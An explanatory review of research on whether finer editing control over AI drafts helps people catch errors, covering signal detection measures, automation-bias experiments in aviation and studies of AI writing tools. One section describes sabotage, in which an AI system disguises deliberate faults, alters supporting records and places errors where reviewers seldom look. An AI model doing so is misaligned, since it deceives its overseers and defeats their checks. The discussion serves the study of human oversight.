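# Does Finer Editing Control over AI Drafts Help People Catch Errors?

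## What counts as editing control and what counts as catching an error

In human review of AI drafts, a person checks an AI system's text, computer code, analyses or plans before anyone uses them. Editing control is the reviewer's power to change that work. Some products only let the reviewer accept or reject a whole draft. Others ask the reviewer to decide on each proposed edit, let them rewrite the text freely, or show a plan whose steps they can change. Whether people with finer control catch more of the AI's mistakes, or only feel more involved, is an empirical question.

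The distinction matters because law and safety practice both rely on the reviewer. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can, where appropriate, disregard, override or reverse its output, and can stop the system. A person can have all of these powers and still miss a mistake. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight into monitoring, which means checking what the system does against some standard, and intervening. In their account, people can intervene only if they understand enough to see that action is needed and have enough control to take it. Editing control plainly gives them the latter, but it is much less obvious whether it improves their understanding.

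### Levels of control

Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant for an email inviting a supplier to a meeting. The calendar lists the meeting for 21 May. The draft reads well but gives the date as 12 May.

An intervention point is a place in the work where the interface lets a person stop, change or refuse what the AI has produced. Granularity is the size of the unit the person can act on there. The coarsest arrangement is accept/reject review of the whole draft, where the manager can send the email or refuse it, but not edit it. Noticing the wrong date is enough to stop the mistake, but refusing the email also discards every sound sentence, and the next draft may contain the same date. A busy person might let a doubtful detail pass to avoid this.

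Now suppose the manager wrote the email and asked the AI to polish it. The AI proposes six edits, one of which changes 21 May to 12 May, and the manager accepts or rejects each. The manager can now reject the wrong date and keep the other five edits. This is still accept/reject review, but of individual edits, and it covers only what the AI changed. If the manager had mistyped the date and the AI had left it alone, there would be no edit to the date to accept or reject.

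In free editing, the manager can correct the date directly. But a plain text window doesn't draw attention to the date, so the manager may well change the greeting and press send without fixing the date.

Users may also be able to control the steps behind a draft. The assistant might first display a plan to take the date from last week's messages, list the agenda and write the invitation. A manager who knows that the meeting has moved can change the source of the date to the calendar before the mistake reaches the text. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which concerns AI systems that take actions in software on a user's behalf, distinguishes users who edit such a plan directly from users who can only request changes and wait for the agent to produce a new plan. Editing the plan doesn't prevent every error, since an assistant can follow a correct plan and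 still copy the date wrongly. *TreeWriter* (2026) describes the opposite limitation in inline editors, which rework selected text but typically operate on a sentence or paragraph without regard to the structure of the whole document.

With the finest control, the manager composes the email word by word from alternatives the tool offers. For the date, the list might include both 12 and 21, and the manager can still pick one without thinking about which is right. *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (2025) treats the size of a suggestion, from single words upwards, as a design decision, and acknowledges that writers can still accept suggestions rapidly and uncritically.

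Actual products mix these forms. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes an editor that shows suggestions in grey. The writer presses one key to accept a suggestion up to the next punctuation mark, and can then edit the accepted words freely. Two interfaces being compared therefore often differ in several ways at once, including how much text each decision covers, how freely the writer can rewrite it, and how often the writer has to stop and decide.

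Granularity also differs from level of automation, which measures how much a machine does without a person. Human factors researchers have used levels of automation for decades, a practice the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote operation of undersea equipment. For example, an agent that plans everything alone but pauses before every action does a lot by itself while still giving its user very fine control.

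### Engagement and detection

Engagement means how involved people are in editing, as shown by the edits they make, the time they spend, and the control or ownership they report. Detection means whether they caught the draft's errors or left them in. It is easy to measure engagement and assume that people also caught the errors.

The email shows the difference between editing a draft and catching an error. One manager warms up the greeting, cuts a sentence and adds a phone number, but sends the message with the wrong date, 12 May. Another only corrects the date to 21 May. The first manager made three times as many edits, but only the second caught the error. A third manager notices that the date is wrong but changes it to 22 May, which would count as an edit in the right place even though the date is still wrong.

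Sorting edits by type helps only a little in identifying which ones caught errors. *Editing with AI* (2025), a paper on doctors who revise AI-drafted answers to patients, sorts edits into corrections, additions, deletions and rewordings. But an addition may fix a dangerous omission or just add a pleasantry, and a deletion may remove a falsehood or just a sentence the doctor found dull. Someone has to check each change against the facts. The number of edits can even be a misleading measure of error detection, because a careful reviewer has little to change in a good draft.

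Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, propose edit distance, the amount of change between the draft and the final text, as a measure of how much AI output a person adopts. To test whether people can tell a fluent answer from a correct one, they turn instead to controlled studies with planted errors.

An author may reasonably want a text to feel like their own. *Ai.llude* (2024) draws on earlier work that linked interactivity and control in writing tools to a sense of engagement and ownership, and *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) includes the wish to keep editorial control among the things that writers bring to such tools. But the EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), calls human oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. A reviewer's feeling of control is poor evidence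 of that impact, much as felt trust is poor evidence of behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which an observer can see case by case.

### Two reviewers compared

Counting the errors a reviewer catches is better than counting edits, but it gives a perfect score to a reviewer who changes everything. Signal detection theory addresses this problem. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to the oversight of AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, and Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) use it to score people who check AI drafts in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*.

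The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty items that the reviewer flags or corrects. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags or changes as if they were faulty. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas that turn the two rates into a measure of sensitivity, d', and a measure of the reviewer's criterion, c:

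d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. In this model, each passage arouses some suspicion in the reviewer, and faulty passages arouse more on average. Sensitivity is the distance between the average suspicion for faulty passages and for sound ones, in standard deviations. At zero sensitivity, the reviewer cannot tell the two apart. The criterion, c, is how much suspicion the reviewer needs before flagging a passage. It is positive when the reviewer is reluctant to flag and negative when the reviewer flags readily.

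Suppose a hypothetical draft has 100 passages, 20 of them faulty. Reviewer A can only flag passages, while Reviewer B has finer control and can change them.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty passages flagged or changed | 12 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Sound passages flagged or changed | 8 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Hit rate | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| False alarm rate | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Sensitivity d' | 1.53 | 1.35 |
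| Criterion c | 0.51 | 0 |

For A, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.10) is −1.282, which gives a d' of 1.53 and a c of 0.51. For B, the z scores are 0.674 and −0.674, which gives a d' of 1.35 and a c of 0.

B catches three more errors than A because B is more willing to change things, but B tells good passages from bad less well. If A kept the same sensitivity but were as ready to act as B, with c at zero, A would catch between 15 and 16 of the faulty passages and wrongly flag about 18 of the sound ones, which is better than B on both counts. In a study that reported only hits, B's result would look like an improvement due to the finer control.

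That willingness may still be useful. B has three more hits than A and twelve more false alarms, so B is the better reviewer wherever a missed error does more than four times the harm of a needless change. This seems quite likely for a wrong meeting date. A needless change to wording that lawyers have already agreed, however, may do as much damage as a miss. Separating d' from c is useful in practice because they call for different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov cite factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in criterion, and the remedies based on this finding would not work if the inspectors were losing sensitivity instead.

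These measures assume that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for faulty and sound items. They also break down when a rate is 0 or 1. A reviewer who catches every fault, for example, has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. A common repair adds one half to the number of hits and one to the number of faulty items, so that 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21, and makes the same adjustment to false alarms and sound items. With only 20 faulty passages each, the difference in d' between A and B could easily be due to chance, and a real experiment would need many more passages or reviewers to establish it. Some researchers define hits and false alarms the other way round. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit is the acceptance of correct AI advice and a false alarm is the acceptance of incorrect advice, so a high false alarm rate there corresponds to a low hit rate here.

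### From looking to fixing

Neither d' nor c reveals where in the review an error slipped past. For that it helps to break the work into a chain. An error goes away only if the reviewer looks at it, notices it and fixes it correctly, and any new errors that the reviewer makes while editing count against the total:

net errors removed = (errors present × share looked at × share of those noticed × share of those fixed correctly) − new errors

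This is a way to compare cases rather than an established model. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, by Gaube and colleagues, gives a similar account, in which error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work.

Suppose a reviewer properly examines 80% of 20 faulty passages, notices the fault in 75% of those and repairs 90% of the faults noticed. That removes 10.8 errors on average. An editing tool that made every repair succeed would raise the average to 12. Getting the reviewer to examine every passage with the original tool would raise it to 13.5. Free editing most directly helps with repair, which already had the highest success rate of the three steps in this example.

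Finer control could also help or hinder the earlier links. Deciding on each edit separately puts every edit in front of the reviewer, who may look harder or may start to click through them by habit. Small units may isolate a fault, or may remove the context that would have exposed it. Checking also often requires a source outside the text, which editing control cannot replace. Nothing in the email conflicts with 12 May, for example, so the manager has to open the calendar to check the date.

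Subtracting the errors an editor introduces can change the result. If B repairs all 15 faults correctly but spoils 4 of the 20 sound passages, the net gain is 11 and the draft still contains 9 errors. If someone repairs the 12 faults A flagged and leaves the sound passages alone, 8 errors remain. A study that counts flags measures only whether people notice errors, so its hit rate is not directly comparable with one based on the corrected text.

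### Accidents, planted errors and sabotage

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid, or to stop looking for problems that it does not report. Overreliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, whether or not the person trusts the AI. A manager who distrusts the assistant but sends the wrong date anyway because they are short of time has overrelied on it. A cognitive forcing function is an interface element that makes a person reason about the output before going on, such as a box where the manager must enter the date from the calendar before sending the email.

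A planted error is a fault that experimenters put into AI output so that they can count how often people miss it. In ordinary work nobody knows how many errors a draft contains, so nobody can calculate the share that people catch. In the test that Peh and colleagues designed, code inserts the errors after the model has replied, because the model refused instructions to state a falsehood and sometimes explained why, which revealed the planted error. They also place true but surprising statements beside the errors, because if the test counted only caught errors, people could score better just by flagging more statements.

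Sabotage is a fault that a person or an AI system introduces deliberately and disguises as ordinary work. Scalable oversight means methods that let people supervise AI work they could not fully check on their own. Both concepts apply when a capable system produces more work, or harder work, than its reviewers can follow, and some of it may be deliberately wrong.

An accidental error and a deliberately disguised one can look identical on the page but need different checks. An accidental wrong date isn't placed to avoid the manager's checks. It may clash with the weekday or an earlier message, so a consistency check or a random sample has a fair chance of finding it. A saboteur can choose a date that fits the weekday, change the earlier message to match, and put the error where reviewers seldom look. Rereading the email more carefully will then help little. The manager needs a record the saboteur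 could not have altered, such as the supplier's own confirmation, and may also need to inspect the steps actually taken, because the displayed plan could show nothing wrong.

Auditors also distinguish fraud from error, as in the Financial Reporting Council's standard for British audits, *ISA (UK) 240* (2021). The council warns that the risk of missing a misstatement in accounts may be higher when it results from fraud, which can involve carefully organised schemes. A reviewer's hit rate on planted mistakes may therefore overstate their chance of catching sabotage. When sabotage is rare, false alarms can also far outnumber real catches. If one passage in 1,000 is sabotage, and Reviewer A catches it as often as ordinary mistakes, A has a 60% chance of flagging it but will also flag about 100 sound passages.

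## Pilots and operators: active control compared with monitoring

The idea that people catch more errors when they act on the work themselves comes largely from research on aircraft and industrial plants. As machines took over more flying and process control, pilots and operators spent more time watching. When something went wrong, they were often slow to notice and unsure what to do. Human factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop effect.

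In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) attribute out-of-the-loop problems to lapses of attention during long monitoring, too much trust in the machine, a poor grasp of what the system is doing, and the loss of manual skill. They count accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as a passive role, because the person reads and judges information but doesn't plan or carry out any actions. By that standard, a manager who can only send or reject an email drafted by an AI is out of the loop.

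### What automation leaves to the person

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied situation awareness in a navigation task that they automated with an expert system, a program built around specialist knowledge. Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, divide situation awareness into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. For the email about the meeting on 21 May, that would mean seeing the date in the draft, realising that it clashes with the calendar and foreseeing that the supplier will turn up nine days early.

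After the expert system failed, slow decisions were associated with low situation awareness. The amount of control people had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost, and Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. However, they measured performance by how long people took to decide after a failure, not by whether people noticed a mistake.

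A later scale, which Kaber and Endsley tested, has ten levels and divides the work into four functions. Six of the levels show the range:

| Level | Monitors the situation | Generates options | Selects one | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
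| Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Thirty students worked at these levels on a game-like task in which boxes moved towards a deadline at the centre of a screen. The students had to eliminate boxes before they reached the centre, but there were always too many to eliminate them all. In some trials the automation failed at three random times, and the student had to work by hand for a minute. In others, the experimenters froze the screen and asked the student what was happening in the task.

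While the automation was working, students dealt with the most boxes when they devised the strategy themselves and the computer helped carry it out. They did worse when the computer also helped devise the strategy. The results seem to support active control only up to a point, because students dealt with far fewer boxes, and let the most expire, when they did everything themselves. People can overlook things because they have too much to do by hand.

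### Flying with an imperfect aid

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick came closer to measuring whether people catch errors. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty students flew simple simulated flights. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button at certain points on a map, and responded when a gauge entered its red zone.

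Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could fail but said the other instruments were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce 6 that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction for another 6.

This design separates omission errors from commission errors. An omission error is a failure to respond to a problem because the aid did not report it. Kaber and Endsley give the example of a Northwest Airlines jet that crashed at Detroit in 1987. The crew had not set the flaps and slats correctly for take-off, and the automatic warning they relied on did not work. A commission error is following a wrong instruction or warning, either without checking it or despite evidence against it.

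| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed when the aid was silent | 2.44 of 6 (41%) | 0.18 of 6 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed | 3.92 of 6 (65%) | No instructions given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Skitka also reports that the aided students were 65% accurate on the six silent events, but they missed an average of 2.44 of the six, which makes their accuracy 59%. The 59% figure matches the 41% error rate given in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), an account of the published paper.

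The students with the aid did better overall. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. If people behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, the gains and losses would cancel out once it failed on about one event in five, though in practice people would probably become more careful.

Both groups had the same instruments and buttons, so students with the aid could still respond to a gauge at any moment. They nevertheless missed far more events than students without it. This matters for the question of editing control because the students' ability to act did not keep them watching the gauges.

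The students also did not trust the aid blindly. They underestimated its reliability, guessing that it caught about 81% of events and gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, while the true figure for both was 94%. But students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

A second experiment in the same report, with 144 students, tested several remedies. Performance did not measurably change when students had a second crew member, saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction, or were told that they must verify instructions. Training them about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 of 6 with ordinary training to 2.59, but had no effect on omissions. This may be because people can check a wrong instruction but get no cue when the aid is silent.

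Professional pilots made commission errors too. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display showed a false engine-fire message. The pilots were reminded before flying that five other indicators of a fire were available. Nearly all shut down an engine anyway, although they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

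### Eighteen experiments combined

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They treated a system as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage or took over later stages. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each one and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1.

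Across 16 experiments, more automation tended to go with better routine performance (average tau 0.51). It also tended to go with worse performance when the automation broke down and people had to take over (−0.34 across nine experiments), and with poorer situation awareness (−0.29 across 11). The meta-analysts found no degree of automation that brought the benefit without some drawback, and they doubt the simple advice that a medium level is best.

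Performance after a breakdown seemed to suffer mainly when automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that involved this change, the average for routine performance rose to 0.68, and the average for performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The second average is much weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, according to the values listed for each.

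In these experiments, performance after a failure means how well people took over a task that the machine had stopped doing, not whether they found a hidden mistake while it kept running. The situation awareness measure is closer to error detection because it includes errors of omission and commission, but it mixes them with questionnaires and tests of what people knew about the situation. Its results are also less consistent. Five of the 11 experiments showed awareness falling as automation increased, four showed no relation, and two showed it rising.

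In a reply to Kaber about levels of automation, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They think complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones, so their behaviour is essentially unpredictable. The meta-analysis can't really settle this because, although it found the same pattern with experts as with novices, only three of its 18 experiments used experts.

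### When acting gets in the way

Some evidence suggests instead that active control can make failures harder to detect. Ephrath and Curry (1977), in *Detection by Pilots of System Failures During Instrument Landings*, had 15 professional pilots land a simulator in zero visibility. On each landing approach, the pilots either monitored the autopilot or did some or all of the flying themselves. They took longer to detect failures on an axis, such as pitch, that they were flying by hand, and the failures they missed were also on axes under manual control. Workload was highest when the pilots were flying and lowest when they were only monitoring, so flying may have left them less attention for detecting failures.

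Results from air traffic control are more favourable to active control. In a simulation with 18 controllers, both passive monitoring and heavy traffic made them worse at detecting conflicts between aircraft. Endsley and Rodgers showed 20 experienced controllers recordings of incidents in which aircraft had come too close together. As the workload grew, the controllers appeared to pay less attention to some aircraft to keep track of the more important ones. All 20 were only watching, so the study can't show whether active controllers would have done better.

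Monitoring can free up attention, and the effect depends on where that attention goes. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research, concludes that drivers of automated cars have worse situation awareness than manual drivers if they turn to other tasks. It is less clear whether they look away from the road more. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on workload and glances away from the road as mixed.

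In *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (2018), Endsley, who did much of the work on the out-of-the-loop effect, warns that the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its overseers are to have the awareness they need to take over. She still recommends goal-level control, rather than the finest control available, for crewed and uncrewed vehicles working together, because it keeps the system simple to operate. An operator who has to specify every movement is engaged but may have no time to check whether the vehicle is going to the right place.

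### From gauges to drafts

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) draws lessons for people who oversee AI from incidents in aviation, driving and air defence. Some of the experimental findings seem to apply to reviewing text and code, but others need to be applied with more care.

The distinction between omission and commission errors also applies to AI editing. Suppose the AI polishes the manager's own email and wrongly changes 21 May to 12 May. Accepting that change is a commission error, while overlooking a mistyped date that the AI left alone is an omission error. Asking the manager to accept or reject each edit gives them a chance to catch the wrong change, but may make them more likely to miss the mistyped date if they assume the AI has checked everything else.

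The error rates from Skitka's study can't be applied directly to people reviewing drafts. Her students could check an instruction by glancing at a gauge on the same screen, and they knew that the gauge was right. The manager has to open the calendar, and a programmer may have to follow a value through several files. Since many students skipped a check that took only a glance, reviewers might skip these longer checks more often. But the students were also steering with a joystick, and a gauge they missed returned to normal after ten seconds, whereas a reviewer can reread a draft.

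People can also read a draft without checking it. People working with instruments make commission errors because they don't consult the other readings, because they see a contradictory reading and discount it, or because they look at it without taking it in. The last seems a particular danger with fluent prose, which a person can read and even polish without testing its claims.

A breakdown in automation is also easier to recognise than an error in an AI draft. When a computer hands back control, the person knows that something has happened, but a draft with one wrong figure looks as complete as a correct one. The finding that automation leaves people less able to take over is therefore only indirect evidence about whether a reviewer will find such an error.

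Free editing also differs from manual control in when the person gets involved. The active participants in these experiments mostly chose what to do before the machine did it, or instead of the machine. A reviewer who edits a finished draft starts after the AI has made its choices. In the meta-analysis's terms, the AI has already crossed the boundary from analysing information to choosing an action. The reviewer can reverse any of those choices but does not have to make them. A manager who looks up the meeting date before opening the draft would be closer to active control.

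## Accepting or rejecting each edit in a document

A reviewer who accepts or rejects each edit still starts after the AI has made its choices, but has to respond to them one at a time. In *Beyond the Chat*, Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) built InkSync, a text editor designed around this kind of control, and tested whether it kept factual errors out of emails. The suggestions came from OpenAI's GPT-4, which was new at the time, so its error rates are weak evidence about current models. The design is still useful because one of the two experiments varied how much help people got with checking but kept their control over edits the same.

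An ordinary chatbot often answers a request for changes with a whole revised draft, which the writer has to compare with the original. When Laban and colleagues surveyed 64 professionals, most said they worked parts of the AI's version into their own text by hand, but 17% said they copied all of it. InkSync shows each edit separately, so the writer doesn't have to compare two drafts.

### How InkSync presents and checks an edit

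The language model returns each suggestion as a structured record containing the exact words to replace, the new words, and a flag for whether the edit adds information to the document. If the draft doesn't contain the words to replace, the program discards the suggestion. Otherwise it underlines them and uses colour to show which words would be added and which removed. A menu beside the edit has an Accept button, which replaces the words, and a Dismiss button, which leaves the draft unchanged.

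Laban and colleagues instructed the model to favour small edits over rewritten paragraphs and to include enough neighbouring words for each edit to make sense by itself. In InkSync, the writer can accept or reject each edit and can also type anywhere in the document at any time. When the chat proposes several edits at once, the writer can click Accept All instead of deciding on each one.

Three further features, called Warn, Verify and Audit, deal with factual errors:

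- **Warn** adds a notice to the menu when an edit contains new, unverified information. The idea is that a model may recognise that a claim is new even when it can't tell that the claim is false. In a sample of 200 edits, the researchers' own labels agreed with the model's flag 97.5% of the time.
- **Verify** is a button beside the warning. It produces a list of web searches that could test the claim, and the writer runs them and decides what to do.
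- **Audit** is a separate view of the document that highlights all the AI's wording that remains in it, with new information in yellow and mere rewording in grey. An auditor can run the same searches and mark each passage as verified, incorrect or not sure, but can't edit the text.

In the supplier email, an AI edit that changed 21 May to 12 May would probably trigger the warning, because 12 May was not in the draft. Neither the warning nor the audit view would flag a date the manager mistyped, because both cover only the AI's wording.

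### Felt control and factual errors

The first experiment tested the editing tools without Warn, Verify or Audit. Laban and colleagues analysed the work of 52 people, who customised emails for an imaginary travel agency. They had to make each email more professional and add suggestions that suited the customer and the destination. Each person used three of six interfaces, in random order, and had about five minutes per email.

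The most relevant comparison is between an ordinary chat that gave advice in a side panel and a chat that placed edits in the document for the writer to accept or dismiss.

| | Ordinary chat | Chat with edits in the document |
|---|---|---|
| Felt in control (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Found suggestions easy to integrate (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Typos and informal phrases left per email | 12.8 | 11.6 |
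| Custom recommendations per email | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| Major factual errors | 5 in 29 emails | 5 in 30 emails |
| Minor factual errors | 6 in 29 emails | 15 in 30 emails |

People felt somewhat more in control when the edits appeared in the document, but even this difference is uncertain because each average has a standard error of 0.2. Those who edited entirely by hand also averaged 4.3. The improvements in typos and recommendations were not statistically significant, and major factual errors were equally common with both kinds of chat.

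Minor errors were more common with in-document edits. This may be partly because people added more recommendations and so had more chances to be wrong, but the rate per recommendation was also higher, at roughly 9 per 100 compared with 5. With so few errors, the difference is only weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that accepting edits one by one made people better at spotting false claims.

Laban and colleagues report major errors in 14.8% of emails written with the four interfaces that had a conversational AI, and in 6% of those written with the other two, manual editing and a style checker. Their counts are 18 of 126 emails, which is 14.3% rather than 14.8%, and 4 of 66. But emails from the conversational interfaces contained many more recommendations, and both groups had about 3 major errors per 100 recommendations. The conversational interfaces may therefore have led to more errors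 mainly because they led people to add more recommendations, rather than because people checked each one less carefully.

These figures are probably also too low. GPT-4 listed possible errors in each email, and the researchers reviewed the list. They confirmed only about one in five of the listed errors, and did not count any that GPT-4 had missed. Since GPT-4 had also written the suggestions, it may have overlooked some of its own mistakes.

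### Help with checking

In the second experiment, Laban and colleagues had 35 people customise emails about Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia, which the researchers expected them to know less well. The system alternated between its normal instructions and hidden ones that told the model to introduce subtle factual errors, so about half of the suggested edits were wrong. A web search could expose these errors.

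In the first task, participants could accept or dismiss each edit but had no special help with checking. In the second, they also had Warn and Verify.

| Average per session | Per-edit decisions alone | With Warn and Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate edits suggested | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Inaccurate edits suggested | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Checks started with Verify | 0 | 2.1 |
| Inaccurate edits accepted | 2.3 | 1.7 |
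| Inaccurate edits kept out | 23.4% | 43.5% |

In the first task, people could accept or reject each edit, but they lacked a reason to doubt a particular edit and a quick way to find evidence outside the document. They let through more than three-quarters of the false claims. In the second task, they had both the reason and the evidence within reach, and they still let through more than half. Finer control can't explain the improvement, because in both tasks people had the same control over edits and could dismiss a false claim with one click.

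In *Beyond the Chat*, the share of inaccurate edits that people accepted fell from about 77% to 57%, a reduction of roughly a quarter. The paper's introduction reports a 44% reduction in the number accepted, which the results don't support. That figure seems to be the share of inaccurate edits that people didn't accept in the second task, rounded up from 43.5%.

An inaccurate edit counts as "kept out" whenever a participant dismissed it, whatever the reason. Someone might reject a false sentence about a beach because it sounds like an advertisement. Laban and colleagues don't report how many accurate edits people dismissed, so we can't calculate a false alarm rate or sensitivity. If participants also dismissed about 23% of the accurate edits in the first task, they weren't telling true from false at all. Some of the gain in the second task could also come from a shift in criterion, because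 the warning appeared on true additions as well as false ones and may have made people more willing to dismiss both.

Task order may also have contributed. Laban and colleagues say they randomised the order of interfaces in the first experiment, but for the second they list the tasks in sequence and don't mention randomisation. If everyone did the task without Warn and Verify first, they had more practice, and perhaps more suspicion, when they started the second task. In the final survey, participants gave an average of only 3.2 out of 5 when asked whether the system's information was accurate.

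The short sessions probably limited how much people checked, and people might have caught more errors with more time. A check took 44 seconds on average, so checking all six or so suggestions would have taken about four and a half of the five minutes.

The high error rate has the opposite effect. When half of all edits are false, a person who checks every edit comes across an error about every minute and a half. If one edit in 50 were false, they would come across one about every 37 minutes, and many people would stop checking long before that. Rare errors are more realistic for current models. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on simulated editing work in 52 professional fields and found that errors were typically sparse but severe, and accumulated unnoticed. By the end of long workflows, even frontier models from early 2026 had corrupted an average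 of 25% of the content.

### A separate audit

In the third task, participants spent five minutes auditing an email that someone had edited earlier. When editors had used Warn and Verify, they and the auditors together prevented or detected 73% of the inaccurate edits. The editors alone had prevented 43.5%, so the auditors seem to have marked about half of the rest as incorrect.

The auditors did this without being able to change the text, so someone still has to correct the errors they mark. They had a view of the AI's contributions and were told to verify all of them, whereas the editors had an email to finish. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the audit view from the effect of having nothing to do except check. The researchers also chose emails with at least five AI edits, both accurate and inaccurate, so the result may not hold for documents with only one false statement.

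### Does separating the edits help?

The second experiment had no condition in which people accepted or rejected a whole draft, so it can't show whether separate decisions are better than one. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) planned to include such a comparison in *Think Before You Accept*. Students in a data science course wrote short research proposals and received eight AI suggestions for improving them, four of which were deliberately flawed. One cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another recommended irrelevant data.

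Some students had to decide on each suggestion separately. Others saw a single prompt to apply all the changes, as in many commercial assistants. A configuration error prevented students in the second group who wanted only some of the suggestions from selecting more than one, which spoiled the comparison.

Tao and colleagues also measured how often students accepted sound suggestions. Students who decided on each suggestion separately adopted 81% of the sound ones and 65% of the flawed ones. If rejecting a suggestion counts as flagging it, the hit rate is 0.35 and the false alarm rate is 0.19. These students could only weakly tell sound suggestions from flawed ones (d' is about 0.5), and they were reluctant to reject anything (c is about 0.6). Adoption of flawed suggestions fell to 41% among students who also had to justify each decision in writing.

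Some evidence suggests that a change is easier to notice when the text around it stays the same, but it comes from AI reviewers. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, altered one qualifier in each of 80 passages, for example turning "roughly 1.5 percent" into "exactly 1.5 percent". Four AI models then judged whether the new version kept the original meaning. The models wrongly approved the change more often when an AI had also rewritten the text around the altered sentence than when the qualifier was the only change, by between 23 and 60 percentage points.

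People may not behave like these models, and the rewriting may have changed the meaning in other ways. Kaliutau found signs of this in 20 of 24 rewrites. But the result gives a plausible reason to show edits separately. It also resembles the InkSync result in one respect. When the models received a short checklist of things to compare, such as certainty and frequency, false approvals of the same rewrites fell by 24 to 76 points.

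Noticing a change was not always enough to prevent a bad edit. One model's review noted that "often" had become "always", but called the change minor and approved the rewrite. A person deciding whether to accept an edit can make the same mistake, and displaying the changed word more clearly would not prevent it.

### Tools judged mainly by experience

Much of the research on finer control in writing tools measures how people feel and behave, and leaves open whether they catch more errors.

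*TreeWriter* describes software that arranges a long document as a tree, in which outline points branch into sections and paragraphs. Writers can ask the AI to work on one branch at a time. Before a change takes effect, a window shows the old text beside the new, with the differences highlighted, and the writer can edit the proposed text before accepting it. Twelve students used both this software and Google Docs with the Gemini assistant to revise 4,000-word articles and write short essays.

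After revising the articles, the students rated their control over edits at 5.0 out of 7 with the tree and 3.75 with Google Docs, though this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They valued being able to limit a change to one node, and one said the highlighting saved time. Many admitted that they often accepted suggestions without close inspection, even though the window showed them the differences.

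The researchers planted no factual errors and didn't measure how many mistakes people caught. One student noticed that the AI had turned a point about plagiarism into one about cheating, but this doesn't show how many other errors the students missed. In a separate two-month trial with eight researchers, one found it hard to tell AI text from human text in sections written by colleagues. InkSync's audit view addresses this problem by tracing the origin of each passage.

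*AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) tested a different way to break up the AI's help. The system attaches short comments to particular words or sentences, and the writer makes the changes. Twenty-two students revised essays both with these comments and with an ordinary chat interface. With each interface, they spent up to eight minutes on wording and grammar in one essay and up to eight on the structure of another.

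When revising wording and grammar, the students pasted an average of 199 words at a time from the chat and 35 from the comments. They changed 22.5% of the document with the chat and 6.8% with the comments. When they worked on structure, they again pasted smaller pieces from the comments, but the share of the document they changed did not differ significantly between the two. One student said of the chat, "I kind of just copy-pasted the whole revised essay."

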